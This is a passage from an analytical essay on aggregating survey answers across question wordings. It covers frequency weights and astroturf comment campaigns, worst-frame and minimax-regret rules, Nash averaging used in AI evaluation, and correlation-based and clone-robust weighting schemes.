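Someone who wants to move the average now has to add statements instead of frames. If a campaign adds m statements that all use frame j to N existing ones, the frame average moves a fraction m/(N + m) of the way towards v_j. The same formula applies to copies under equal weights, except that N and m there count listed frames instead of statements.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 statements use "welfare" and 300 use "assistance to the poor". A campaign adds 750 messages about "assistance to the poor", so the proportions become 40% and 60%. The frame average rises from 35% to 47.4%, although nobody has changed their answer under either wording. If the campaign adds 1,075 messages instead, the average reaches 50%, and any further messages make spending go up. Under equal weights, adding one phrase to the list was enough to raise spending.

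The protection therefore works only to the extent that adding statements is expensive. Placing a thousand articles in national newspapers would be expensive, but sending a thousand e-mails or posting a thousand comments costs very little.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's report *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and a single college student used software to submit 7.7 million against it under invented names. Frequency weights based on these comments would mostly have measured the effort that went into faking them.

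Many of the comments were easy to recognise as copies. The Pew Research Center found in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many Inaccuracies and Duplicates* (2017) that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. Other copies were harder to recognise. In *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao identified about 1.3 million comments that seemed to come from one template, with synonyms swapped in phrase by phrase, so a program that deletes only exact copies would have kept most of them.

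Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) point out in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* that generative AI can now write thousands of versions of a claim at almost no cost, from close paraphrases to loosely related arguments. They doubt that any fixed threshold could reliably separate copies from independent messages, but they prove that suitable weights can cap what a campaign gains from close copies, however many it adds.

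Deleting repeated messages can be as unfair as discarding identical ballots, since thousands of people may sign the same letter because they agree with it. If the aim is to count supporters, the natural remedy is to verify who they are and count each person once. But that turns the exercise into a poll or petition, which no longer measures how often the public encounters a frame.

Whether repetition distorts the weights depends on what they are for. If they predict which frames people will encounter, a million unread comments should count for nothing, but a repeated television advertisement should count according to its audience, because it changes what people hear. If the weights express how much each frame deserves to count, paying to repeat a frame doesn't make it deserve more weight, and the surveyor needs a reason for weighting by frequency.

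### Money and access

Besides rewarding repetition by identifiable campaigns, these weights would favour the language of those who already have access to the media, even if there were no fake messages. Companies, parties and governments can afford press officers and advertising, and journalists quote them more often than they quote people on benefits.

A defender of these weights can reasonably reply that a forecast of public opinion should reflect the influence of money, because people do form their views in a debate that money influences. An average that ignored this would describe the opinion of an imaginary public. But the reply doesn't help a planner who wants to act on people's own preferences, because the weights would give extra influence to whoever paid for the debate.

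The surveyor could limit the influence of money by giving each side, or each kind of source, a fixed share of the weight. If supporters and opponents of higher spending each got half, neither side could gain by publishing more, though frequency would still decide which phrases count most within each half. But someone would then have to decide how many sides there are and who belongs to each. A group might also claim two shares by splitting into two organisations, a defect that equal weights also have.

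### When the language changes

Kinder and Sanders took their two frames from William Gamson and Andre Modigliani's work on how the media presented affirmative action. In the 1960s and early 1970s, opponents mostly spoke of unfair or undeserved advantage. By 1984 the dominant frame was reverse discrimination. *Americans for Meritocracy*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, describes a later change in legal challenges to racial preferences in admissions. These challenges used to focus on harm to white students, but the case the Supreme Court decided in 2023 focused on discrimination against Asian applicants.

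Frequency weights change as language changes, so the frame average can change even if nobody's opinion does. Suppose the share of statements using "welfare" had fallen from 70% to 40% between the surveys of 1984 and 2018. With Smith and Son's figures, the frame average would have risen from 36.0% to 53.4%, an increase of 17.3 points. If the weights had stayed at 70% and 30%, it would have risen by only 2.4 points, so the other 14.9 points would come from the change in language.

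Statisticians face the same difficulty with price indices, because people change what they buy while prices are changing. They often hold the basket of goods fixed for a time. A surveyor could likewise fix the weights for several years and publish the answers under each frame, so that readers could distinguish changes in the answers from changes in the weights. The weights would gradually go out of date, and someone would have to decide when to revise them.

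The frames used in public debate may also change before most people's thinking does. In 1986 Kinder and Sanders judged undeserved advantage the better of their two frames, although by then reverse discrimination dominated elite discussion. They suspected that ordinary people still thought in the older way, which would explain why people's answers under that frame fitted better with the rest of their opinions. A surveyor who had counted frames in the newspapers of the time would have given more weight to reverse discrimination, the frame Kinder and Sanders considered worse. Counting frames in ordinary conversation might avoid this, but conversations are much harder to collect than newspapers.

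### Repetition and persuasion

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether repeating a frame makes it more influential. Their *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) describes experiments with adults and students on two issues, a proposal to limit urban growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally. They first identified strong and weak frames for each issue. For example, preserving open space was a strong argument for the growth proposal, and building a sense of community was a weak one. They then varied which frames people saw, how often they saw them, and whether they also saw opposing ones. A frame's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated, and competing frames changed each other's effects but did not eliminate them.

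This is a problem for the argument from prediction. Suppose someone has come across "welfare" seven times and "assistance to the poor" three times. If repetition adds nothing and the two frames are equally strong, each should have a weight of one half, and predicted support is 43.25%, not 35%. A stronger frame should have more weight even if it is rarer.

Chong and Druckman's later experiments, in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), are more favorable to frequency weights. When people received competing messages at the same time, the messages tended to cancel out. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. If only the latest message counts, and messages arrive at random in proportion to their frequency, then the chance that a person's latest message uses frame f is w_f, and the frame average is the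 right forecast. But people who thought carefully about the messages gave more weight to the earlier ones, so the forecast would be more accurate for some people than for others.

To forecast the response of anyone who hears both sides together, the surveyor needs to know how strong each frame is and how many different frames the person has heard. If a frame counts once however often people hear it, the surveyor again has to decide whether "caring for the poor" is a new frame or repeats "assistance to the poor".

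## Worst-frame rules

A planner can avoid deciding whether a phrase is a new frame or a repeat by using a rule that doesn't count frames. The worst-frame rule scores each option by its lowest utility under any frame, then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose that a person's utilities for two options, A and B, are comparable across two frames:

| Option | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Average | Average with frame 2 listed twice | Worst frame |
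|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.67 | 2 |

With equal weights, A has the higher average, 5 to 4, but listing frame 2 twice gives B the higher average, 4.67 to 3.33. B wins under the worst-frame rule in both cases because its lowest score is 2 and A's is 0.

### A planner without a single set of weights

The weighted-sum theorem assumed a planner who could settle on one set of weights. For a planner who can't, Naik and Reck adapt a theorem about people who don't know the probabilities they face, which comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The planner has a set Ψ of weightings that all seem plausible, and values each option by the least favourable of them:

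V(x) = the minimum, over all weightings w in Ψ, of w_1 u_1(x) + … + w_n u_n(x).

The difference from the weighted sum lies in how the planner treats hedging. Suppose option X is worth 10 under frame 1 and 0 under frame 2, Y is worth 0 and 10, and the planner thinks them equally good. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected utility of 5 under both frames. The independence axiom doesn't allow the planner to prefer the coin toss to Y, since mixing X and Y half and half with Y mustn't separate them. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace that axiom with two conditions:

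- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two prospects are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two prospects with a third in the same proportions can't reverse their ranking, provided that the third is worth the same under every frame.

A prospect worth the same under every frame offers no hedge, so mixing it in gives the planner no reason to change the ranking. Naik and Reck state both conditions for their intrapersonal lotteries. They keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and unanimity, and rule out a planner who is indifferent between everything.

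V is a minimum because uncertainty aversion makes it concave in the frame-by-frame utilities. Its graph therefore never rises above its tangent planes, and V equals the lowest of them at every point. Under certainty independence, adding the same amount to the utility under every frame adds that amount to V, and doubling every utility doubles V. Each tangent plane is therefore a weighted sum of the utilities, with no constant term and with weights that add up to one. Unanimity keeps the weights from being negative, so each tangent plane is a frame average and V is the lowest of these averages.

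In the global version, Ψ contains every possible weighting. V(x) is then the utility of x in its worst frame, because a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest utility in it, and it equals that utility when the worst frame has all the weight. This version suits a planner with no principled way of choosing weights. In the local version, Ψ contains only the weightings within some distance of a best guess. Naik and Reck think this version better suits a planner who has estimated weights statistically, say from experts' choices, but doesn't fully trust the estimate.

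Worst-frame rules also apply to default pension plans. An extreme default, which pushes everyone to opt out, scores badly in the frame where opting out is a real burden, because everyone bears it. A more robust default is the plan the person would choose if opting out were no burden.

### Why copies don't matter to the global rule

Let m(x) be the lowest utility of option x under any listed frame. An exact duplicate of frame j repeats the utility u_j(x), which is already at least m(x), so the minimum does not change. This holds for every option and any number of copies.

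For near-duplicates, suppose that every added frame gives each option a utility within e of its utility under some frame on the original list. If the added frame g is close to the listed frame j, then

u_g(x) ≥ u_j(x) − e ≥ m(x) − e.

The new minimum therefore lies between m(x) − e and m(x), however many such frames someone adds. If x leads y by more than e, then y can't overtake it, because x falls by at most e and y can't rise. B leads A by 2 in the example, so near-duplicates can't change the choice if e is below 2.

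Under a worst-frame rule, if the planner measures distance by the largest difference in utility, adding frames within δ of the originals can't change any score by more than δ, regardless of the original list or the number of frames added. This is more than robustness to approximate clones requires.

The bound depends on comparing each new frame with the original list. If an agency accepts each frame because it is within 0.5 of the previous one, five additions could take B's worst utility from 2 to −0.5, below A's. In the 1984 survey, adding "caring for the poor" leaves the worst-frame score for more spending at 24.4%, which is its support under the "welfare" wording. Under equal weights, the same addition raises the average by 8.5 points.

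### Partial caution

The local version lacks this protection if its best guess is equal weights. Suppose the planner lets the weight on frame 1 differ from the best guess by up to 0.1. With two frames, that weight ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. A's worst case is 4, at a weight of 0.4, and B's is 3.6, at a weight of 0.6, so A wins. Listing frame 2 twice lowers the best guess for frame 1 to a third, so its weight ranges from 0.23 to 0.43. A's worst case is then 2.33 and B's is 4.27, so B wins.

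A planner could keep frame 1 at one half and make the two copies of frame 2 share the other half, but duplicating a frame can still change the result, depending on how the planner measures distance. For example, the planner might limit the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights) to 0.226. With two frames, the weight on frame 1 can then vary by 0.16, and A wins by 3.40 to 3.36. With three, the two copies split the opposite change, so the same shift in frame 1's weight counts as a shorter distance. That weight can then vary by about 0.185, and B wins by 3.26 to 3.15. Adding up the absolute changes instead removes this problem.

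Another local version lets the weights vary as long as every frame keeps at least half of its equal share. An option's value is then halfway between its mean and its minimum. B wins by 3 to 2.5, but if frame 1 is listed twice, A wins by 3.33 to 2.67. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes a family of rules that includes this one. These rules weight an option's scores by their rank from worst to best instead of by frame. With two frames, the worse score has a weight of three quarters and the better score has one quarter.

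Risk aversion leads to a third set of rules between the mean and the minimum. For positive utilities and equal weights, a planner with Naik and Reck's paternalistic risk aversion can rank options by

M(x) = (the average of u_f(x)^(1 − η))^(1/(1 − η)).

Here η measures how much the planner dislikes disagreement between frames. M is the ordinary mean at η = 0, the formula is replaced by the geometric mean at η = 1, and M approaches the minimum as η goes to infinity. At any finite η, however, adding enough copies of a frame brings M arbitrarily close to the utility under that frame.

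The formula needs positive numbers, so the example now gives A a utility of 1 instead of 0 under frame 2. The worst-frame rule still chooses B, by 2 to 1. The table shows how many extra copies of frame 1 make A win.

| η | Copies of frame 1 needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 512 |

The number doubles each time η rises by one, because B's worst utility is twice A's. A planner with a high η is therefore fairly safe from someone who rewords questions by hand, but not from someone who has a computer produce 512 paraphrases.

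### The price of ignoring copies

A theorem by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz explains why the immune rule uses so little information. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, sets out the theorem for choices whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. With frames in place of states, the theorem applies to any rule that ranks options consistently, never penalises an option for doing better under some frame, treats all frames alike and ignores exact duplicates. Such a rule can use only an option's best and worst utilities.

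Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives a short argument that shows why:

| Option | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Copy of frame 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With only frames 1 and 2 on the list, P and Q have the same two utilities in a different order, so a rule that treats frames alike must rank them equally. If the rule also ignores duplicates, adding the copy doesn't change this. Q and R also have the same utilities in a different order, so the rule must rank them equally too. It must therefore rank P and R equally, although R is better under frame 2 and no worse under the others. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule must be sensitive to how we divide up the possibilities, so the partition problem can't be a reason to reject equal weights in particular.

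One objection to the argument is that the two frames are duplicates only with respect to P and Q, since R is worth 2 under frame 2 and 1 under its supposed copy. Gustafsson considers a stricter test that merges two states only if no possible option distinguishes them, and under that test the argument fails. But he expects the test to leave very many separate states, since some possible option would distinguish almost any two, and the same is probably true of wordings.

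The worst-frame rule scores both P and R at 1, leaving them tied. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst utilities, then the third-worst, and so on. It ranks R above P, as it should, but copying a frame can change its rankings. With two frames it ranks P and Q equally, and with the copy added it ranks Q above P.

A rule can consider the best frame as well as the worst and still ignore copies. Hurwicz's own criterion weights an option's best utility by α and its worst by 1 − α. A then scores 10α and B scores 2 + 4α, so A wins if α is above a third, however many copies of either frame there are. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied several of these criteria axiomatically, and Maskin credits him with a theorem that singles out the worst-frame rule, where the extra condition is again a preference for mixtures.

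Only the best and worst utilities count, so over three frames an option worth 0, 0 and 10 is as good as one worth 0, 10 and 0. An even mixture of the two is worth 0, 5 and 5, and the planner must think it at least as good. Lowering the best utility from 10 to 5 therefore hasn't made the option worse. Repeating the step lowers the best utility to 2.5, then to 1.25, and eventually as close to 0 as one likes. If continuity is also assumed, the best utility can't count at all.

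### An adversary who picks the frame

A planner who likes to hedge may do better by choosing between A and B at random. If the planner picks A with probability p, the expected utility is 2 + 8p under frame 1 and 6 − 6p under frame 2. The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at p = 2/7. Expected utility is then 30/7, or about 4.29, under either frame, whereas choosing B guarantees only 2.

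We can treat this as a game against an opponent who picks the frame and wants the planner to do badly. Naik and Reck explain their own results the same way, with an "evil agent" who chooses the weights. If the opponent puts a weight of w on frame 1, A is worth 10w and B is worth 6 − 4w. The opponent keeps the better of the two as low as possible by making them equal, at w = 3/7. The game therefore determines the frame weights, 3/7 and 4/7, so nobody has to supply them. These weights and probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

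When frame 2 appears twice, the opponent can split the 4/7 between the copies in any way without affecting the planner. An even split gives each copy 2/7, and frame 1 keeps its 3/7. Near-duplicates within e lower the guaranteed value by at most e, because they lower the expected utility of any random choice by at most e.

The benefit of randomising exists only before the draw. If the draw selects A, the planner has an option worth nothing under frame 2, and the draw doesn't change which frame reveals the person's true preference. Someone who cares about the final result under each frame has reason to stay with B. The random choice is easier to defend if the planner makes the decision many times, or can give A to two sevenths of a population of similar people.

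The planner can use the weights to rule out weaker options, but not to choose among those that remain. Every option that the planner picks with positive probability must have the same weighted average. Under weights of 3/7 and 4/7, for example, A and B both average 30/7.

### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses such a game to compare AI systems across tasks. The systems correspond to options and the tasks to frames. One player picks a system and the other picks a task, with the second player trying to minimize the first's score. If there are several equilibria, the paper uses the one whose weights have the highest entropy. A system's Nash average is its average score under the resulting task weights.

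One of their examples shows how a near-duplicate task can reverse a ranking:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| Second | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| Third | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

In the game, the opponent gives task 1 a weight of about 0.70 and task 3 about 0.30. The first and third systems tie at 85.06 and the second gets 85. Adding the near-copy changes none of these figures, because the opponent gains nothing by using it. But the opponent also ignores task 2, which isn't a copy of anything. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a few tasks may decide the result despite plenty of other data, and that an evaluator can't make a task count for more under a method that ignores copies.

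Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to the scores of 20 players, mostly programs, on 54 Atari games. A human player tied for first place with the best programs. The researchers took the tie as a sign that too many of the games suited the programs. That may be right, but the tie is weak evidence of equal skill, because all players to whom the equilibrium gives weight must tie. The researchers also acknowledge that the method is only as good as the data, takes control away from the user, and is "a harsh master" because it assumes an adversary.

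Its protection against copies can also fail when several equilibria exist. Suppose option X is worth 5 under both frames, Y is worth 4 and 0, and Z is worth 0 and 3. The planner always picks X, so both frames are equally good for the opponent, and maximum entropy gives each a weight of one half. Y averages 2 and Z averages 1.5. Listing frame 2 twice makes all three weights one third, which lowers Y to 1.33 and raises Z to 2. X still wins, but Z now ranks above Y. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the games with and without the copy have matching equilibria, but this doesn't ensure that maximum entropy selects matching ones.

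Berriaud and Wattenhofer's complaint about brittleness is a fair criticism of these weights. Adding a near-copy of frame 2, under which A is still worth 0 but B is worth 5.9 instead of 6, makes the opponent move all the weight from frame 2 to the near-copy, but the planner's guaranteed value falls only from 4.29 to 4.24. Weights can also jump when no frame is added. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues with three competing systems, a tiny change in the results moves the weights from half on each of two systems to all on one.

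Work since 2025 has extended the method to games with more than two players. These are harder because different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, and the choice between equilibria may depend on copies. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) replace ordinary entropy with a version that gives each group of clones the same total weight. They tested it on 17 language models and 500 prompts, then added as many as 500 redundant prompts chosen to hurt the top model. That model fell sharply under Elo, the chess rating system, but stayed first under their method. (It also judged the answers, so its rank means little, but this doesn't affect the test of redundancy.) The guarantee doesn't hold for near-copies, though they report that the rankings degrade gradually.

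In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid having to select an equilibrium. They minimise the largest gain any player could make by switching strategies, fix that value, and repeat the process for the remaining gains. They chose this method because the maximum and minimum were the only nontrivial operations they knew of that treat all strategies alike and ignore clones. Arrow and Hurwicz proved something close to this for decisions under ignorance.

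Jumping weights also have a remedy, but it makes copies matter again. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the game that makes the equilibrium unique and prevents small payoff changes from moving it far. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights. If this were applied to frames, a weight of w on one frame would add w² to the penalty, but the same weight split equally between two copies would add only half as much. The opponent would then favour frames that have copies.

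### One extreme frame

The worst-frame rule stops people from gaining influence by repeating a frame, but a single new frame can determine the choice. Suppose someone adds a third frame under which A is worth 1 and B is worth −1. B's worst utility falls below A's, and the choice switches to A. Randomising doesn't help much, because the guaranteed value still falls from 4.29 to 0.75 and the new frame gets three quarters of the weight. A new frame can have this effect however many others there are, whereas under equal weights each frame's influence shrinks as the list grows.

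An interested group would therefore look for the most damaging description of the option it opposes, instead of rewording its favourite phrase. If a question that emphasised benefit fraud cut support for more spending to 5%, the option would score 5%, however people answered the other questions.

One reply is to restrict the rule to frames that deserve consideration. Naik and Reck let the planner take the minimum over a chosen subset of frames. This excludes misleading questions, which arguably aren't frames anyway because they misstate the policy's consequences. But many alarming descriptions are accurate, and whoever chooses which of them to include may determine the outcome.

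The local version limits the damage in another way, because no frame can have much more weight than the best guess gives it. But if the planner's best guess is equal weights, duplicated frames are a problem again. A defender of worst-frame rules could also say that one serious objection should be enough to block an option. This is persuasive if the frame might reveal a grave loss to the person, but much less so if it only makes an ordinary policy sound frightening.

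### Levels, agreement and yes-or-no questions

The rule also requires utility levels to be comparable across frames. Subtracting 8 from both utilities under frame 1 makes A worth 2 there and B worth −6. This doesn't change the person's preferences within the frame, and A still leads by one point with equal weights. But B's worst utility is now −6, so the worst-frame rule switches to A.

In another respect, the rule requires less information than a weighted sum. It depends only on which of two utilities is lower, not by how much, so squaring every positive utility under every frame would leave its choices unchanged. Naik and Reck show that, if money provides a common measure, the global rule amounts to choosing the option whose lowest money value across frames is highest. For game-based rules, *Nash without Numbers* (2026) replaces scores with grades, giving each AI system one of four grades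 on each task according to the quarter of the field it falls in. Grades make different scales easier to compare but discard the size of the differences within each quarter.

Another objection is that the rule ignores how many frames agree. Suppose A is worth 10 under nine frames and 1 under a tenth, while B is worth 2 under all ten. The rule chooses B. Ignoring the number of frames protects the planner from padding if the nine are rewordings of one another, but it discards what may be real evidence if they raise nine separate considerations. The rule can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't take the content of the frames into account.

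On a yes-or-no question, the result also depends on how the planner scores each answer. On the working values, the lowest support for more spending is 22.5%. If everyone who didn't say "too little" counts as supporting no increase, the lowest support for that answer is 36%, under "assistance to the poor", so no increase wins. Scored this way, more spending can win only if its lowest and highest levels of support add up to more than 100%, which means the midpoint between them must be above 50%. With two frames, the midpoint is the equal-weights average, which is 43.25% here.

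Other scoring methods give different results. If a policy needs majority support in its worst frame, neither answer qualifies, and the outcome depends on which one the legislature treats as the default. If "about right" counts for neither side, and only 10% say "too much" under "assistance to the poor", more spending wins by 22.5 to 10. A planner can prevent some of this by fixing the scoring before seeing the answers and applying it to both sides, but someone must still decide what an "about right" answer supports.

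### Minimax regret

Minimax regret avoids comparing utility levels across frames. An option's regret under a frame is the gap between its utility and that of the best available option under the same frame. The planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret in frame 1 | Regret in frame 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 |

This rule chooses A, whereas the worst-frame rule chose B. Subtracting 8 from both utilities under frame 1 leaves the regrets unchanged, so utility levels needn't be comparable across frames. Units must be, because the planner still has to know that a loss of 6 under one frame is smaller than a loss of 8 under another.

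Exact duplicates have no effect, since a copy repeats regrets already in the table. A near-duplicate whose utilities are within e of the original's can raise an option's largest regret by at most 2e, because the option's utility and the best alternative's can each shift by e. An extreme frame can still decide the outcome if the options differ enough under it. Randomising gives the same frame weights as before, 3/7 and 4/7, but the planner now picks A with probability 4/7 instead of 2/7.

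The weakness of minimax regret is that, as Gustafsson notes, it violates the requirement that adding an option mustn't change how the others compare. Suppose we add option C, worth 0 under frame 1 and 9 under frame 2. A's regret under frame 2 rises from 6 to 9, while B's rises only from 0 to 3, so B's largest regret is still 8. C's largest regret is 10. Adding C makes the planner switch from A to B, even though C ranks last. A planner who uses this rule therefore has to watch the list of options as well as the list of frames.

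## Weights that make similar frames share their influence

An average can include every frame on the list and still keep duplicates from skewing it much if similar frames split one share of the weight. Statisticians have long calculated such shares from the correlations between measurement errors. Since 2025, computer scientists have also calculated them from the distances between items on a list.

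### Correlated measurements of one quantity

The statistical method drops an assumption behind equal weights, that the errors under different frames are independent. It still assumes that each error averages zero. Let C be the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each frame's error on its diagonal and the covariances between errors everywhere else. The error of the frame average then has a variance of wᵀCw, and the weights that make it as small as possible are

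w = C⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀC⁻¹**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. Physicists use this formula to combine the results of different experiments, and Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, calls it the most popular of the approximate methods. Delemazure and colleagues arrive at the same weights by asking which true value makes the observed scores most likely if the errors are normal.

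A small case shows how the formula works. At the best weights, moving a little weight from one frame to another can't reduce the variance, so every frame's error must have the same covariance with the error of the average. Suppose there are three frames with an error variance of 1. The error under "welfare" is independent of the others, and the errors under two phrases about the poor have a correlation of r. If "welfare" has weight a and each phrase has weight b, the covariances are a and b(1 + r). Setting them equal, with a + 2b = 1, gives

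a = (1 + r)/(3 + r) and b = 1/(3 + r).

The table applies these weights to the working values, assuming that both phrases about the poor get 64%.

| Correlation r | Weight on "welfare" | Weight on each phrase about the poor | Frame average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 46.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.487 | 0.256 | 43.8% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 43.25% |

These weights are equal when the errors are uncorrelated. When the errors are perfectly correlated, the two phrases share the half of the total weight that one of them would have had alone. Any correlation above about 0.02 keeps the average below 50%, so the legislature does not change spending.

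Adding more copies doesn't help much either. A group of k frames whose errors all have a correlation of r with one another is worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent frames, which cannot exceed 1/r. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same ceiling for groups of similar forecasters. At r = 0.9, any number of phrases about the poor is worth at most 1.11 frames and raises the average to at most 44.3%. At r = 0.5, the ceiling is two frames, which brings the average to 50.2%, the same as adding one copy under equal weights.

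### A bias that every frame shares

These weights stop noise from counting twice, but they can't remove an error that all the frames share. Suppose people want to seem generous to an interviewer and so overstate their support for spending by the same unknown amount under every wording. If that amount has variance τ², it adds τ² to every entry of C. Because the weights add up to one, it also adds τ² to the variance of the frame average, whatever the weights are. The best weights therefore stay the same, and the average contains the whole bias.

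Adding frames doesn't reduce an error they all share. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that the loss from individual errors shrinks as a panel grows, while the loss from shared error stays constant. The answers alone also don't reveal whether a shared error exists. In an example from Delemazure and colleagues, two scorers both rate one option at 10 and another at 15. The scorers may both be exactly right, or the options may be equally good and the scorers may share an error. Similarly, if ten wordings of a survey question all leave out what the policy costs, a surveyor can't tell from their agreement that the answers are biased.

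### Where the correlations come from

A surveyor has to estimate C, and a single split-ballot question helps little. Different people hear "assistance to the poor" and "caring for the poor", so the two groups' sampling errors are independent even if the phrases are near-duplicates. A matrix built from those errors alone would give equal weights to samples of equal size and variance. The relevant errors come from the wordings themselves. Estimating their correlation requires answers about many policies under both phrases, and ideally some independent knowledge of what people truly prefer.

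Delemazure and colleagues tested how much data this takes by simulating their group of 24 scorers, 20 of them strongly correlated, with 20 options to rate. They gave a method 100% for choosing the best option and 0% for choosing the worst.

| Method | Average result |
|---|---|
| Best weights, with the correlations known | 95% |
| Best weights, with the correlations estimated from 1,000 other options as well | 95% |
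| Equal weights | 88% |
| One scorer alone | 85% |
| Best weights, with the correlations estimated from the current 20 options | 80% |

With too little data, the sophisticated method did worse than a single scorer. The researchers' own rule, which looks for groups in the pattern of scores and multiplies the groups' totals, reached 95% without extra data. But it reached only 75%, against 86% for the best weights, when there were two options, which is about as many as a question about raising spending has.

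Economists who combine forecasts have a similar problem, called the "forecast combination puzzle," in which simple averages often beat weights that are optimal in theory. *Forecast combinations* (2022) reviews explanations based on estimation error. Equal weights may be slightly wrong, but they don't have to be estimated, and the error from estimating better weights is often larger than the possible gain. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) discusses the simplest case, in which equal weights are best and estimating weights can only make the forecast worse. Unequal weights are more promising when one frame obviously duplicates another, because the possible gain is larger.

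The formula can also produce negative weights. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 point under a precise wording and 2 points under a vaguer one, with a correlation of 0.8. The weights are then 4/3 and −1/3. If 64% support more spending under the precise wording and 70% under the vague one, the estimate is 62%, which is below both answers. When the vaguer wording gives the higher answer, the error the two have in common is probably positive, so the estimate should go down. But a negative weight is hard to accept as a way of respecting preferences, because an increase in support under the vague wording would lower the average. The definition of a frame average used here rules out negative weights, and the best permitted weights in this example are 1 for the precise wording and 0 for the vague one.

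*Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (Valassi and Chierici, 2013) shows that negative weights are always a sign of high correlations. When correlations are that high, assuming an even higher one can make the result look more precise. In the example, a correlation of 1 would imply an error of zero. A surveyor who doesn't know the correlation therefore can't ensure a cautious error estimate by assuming that similar wordings have identical errors.

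### Five requirements for weights based on distance

The statistical method needs a true value and a history of errors. Berriaud and Wattenhofer need neither. They start from a list of items and the distances between them, and ask what properties the weights should have. Their five requirements carry over directly to frames:

- Positivity: every listed frame has a weight above zero.
- Symmetry: if the frames can trade places without changing any of the distances between them, those that trade places have equal weights.
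- Fairness among near-clones: two frames that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: moving every frame slightly, without adding or removing any, changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of a frame has almost no effect on the weight of any frame at least a distance α from the original.

Equal weights meet every requirement except locality, because adding a copy of one frame reduces the weight of every other frame. Nash averaging fails positivity, because its imaginary opponent can give a frame zero weight.

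With four or more candidates, none of the clone-proof voting rules that Delemazure studied is guaranteed to withstand near-clones. The five requirements for weights can all be met at once, but only because Berriaud and Wattenhofer first weakened one they would have liked to keep as it was.

### A conflict between symmetry and full continuity

The stronger requirement, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer call class continuity, is that when near-copies join the list, each original frame and its copies should together keep almost exactly the weight that the original had alone. Someone worried about padding would naturally ask for this, but they prove that it conflicts with the other requirements. Suppose "welfare" is at a point O and a phrase about the poor is at a point P, one unit away.

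1. With only these two frames on the list, symmetry gives each a weight of 1/2.
2. Replace the phrase at P with two phrases, A and B, slightly to either side of P. As they close in on P, class continuity requires their total to approach 1/2. Symmetry divides it equally, so the weight of A approaches 1/4.
3. Split B into B₁ and B₂, which are much closer to each other than to A. Class continuity keeps their total near B's old weight of 1/4. A therefore still has about 1/4, while B₁ and B₂ have about 1/8 each.
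4. Now rearrange A, B₁ and B₂ as a tiny equilateral triangle around P, with all three corners equally far from O. Symmetry gives them equal weights, and their total must again approach 1/2, so the weight of A approaches 1/6.

Both arrangements have one frame at O and three very close to P, and moving those three closer to P makes the difference between the arrangements as small as one likes. Yet A has a weight near 1/4 in one and near 1/6 in the other, so a tiny change in the positions causes a jump in the weights. The unequal arrangement also violates fairness, because A has twice the weight of B₁ even when the two are arbitrarily close.

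The two sets of weights correspond to two sensible ways of grouping the phrases. Making B₁ and B₂ a subgroup within the phrases about the poor gives weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, while putting all three in a single group gives 1/6 each. We can't determine which grouping is right from tiny distances.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness but replace class continuity with locality and a continuity requirement that applies only between lists of the same length. A copy may now take weight from frames within α of it, including frames it doesn't duplicate.

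That choice makes sense when each item's own weight matters, as it does to someone whose post competes for space in a news feed. It is less obviously right for a frame average. The conflict is only over how three neighbouring phrases split a weight of one half. If people answer all three in nearly the same way, either split gives nearly the same average. A surveyor who trusts the distances might therefore prefer to keep each group's total weight fixed and tolerate some unfairness within the group.

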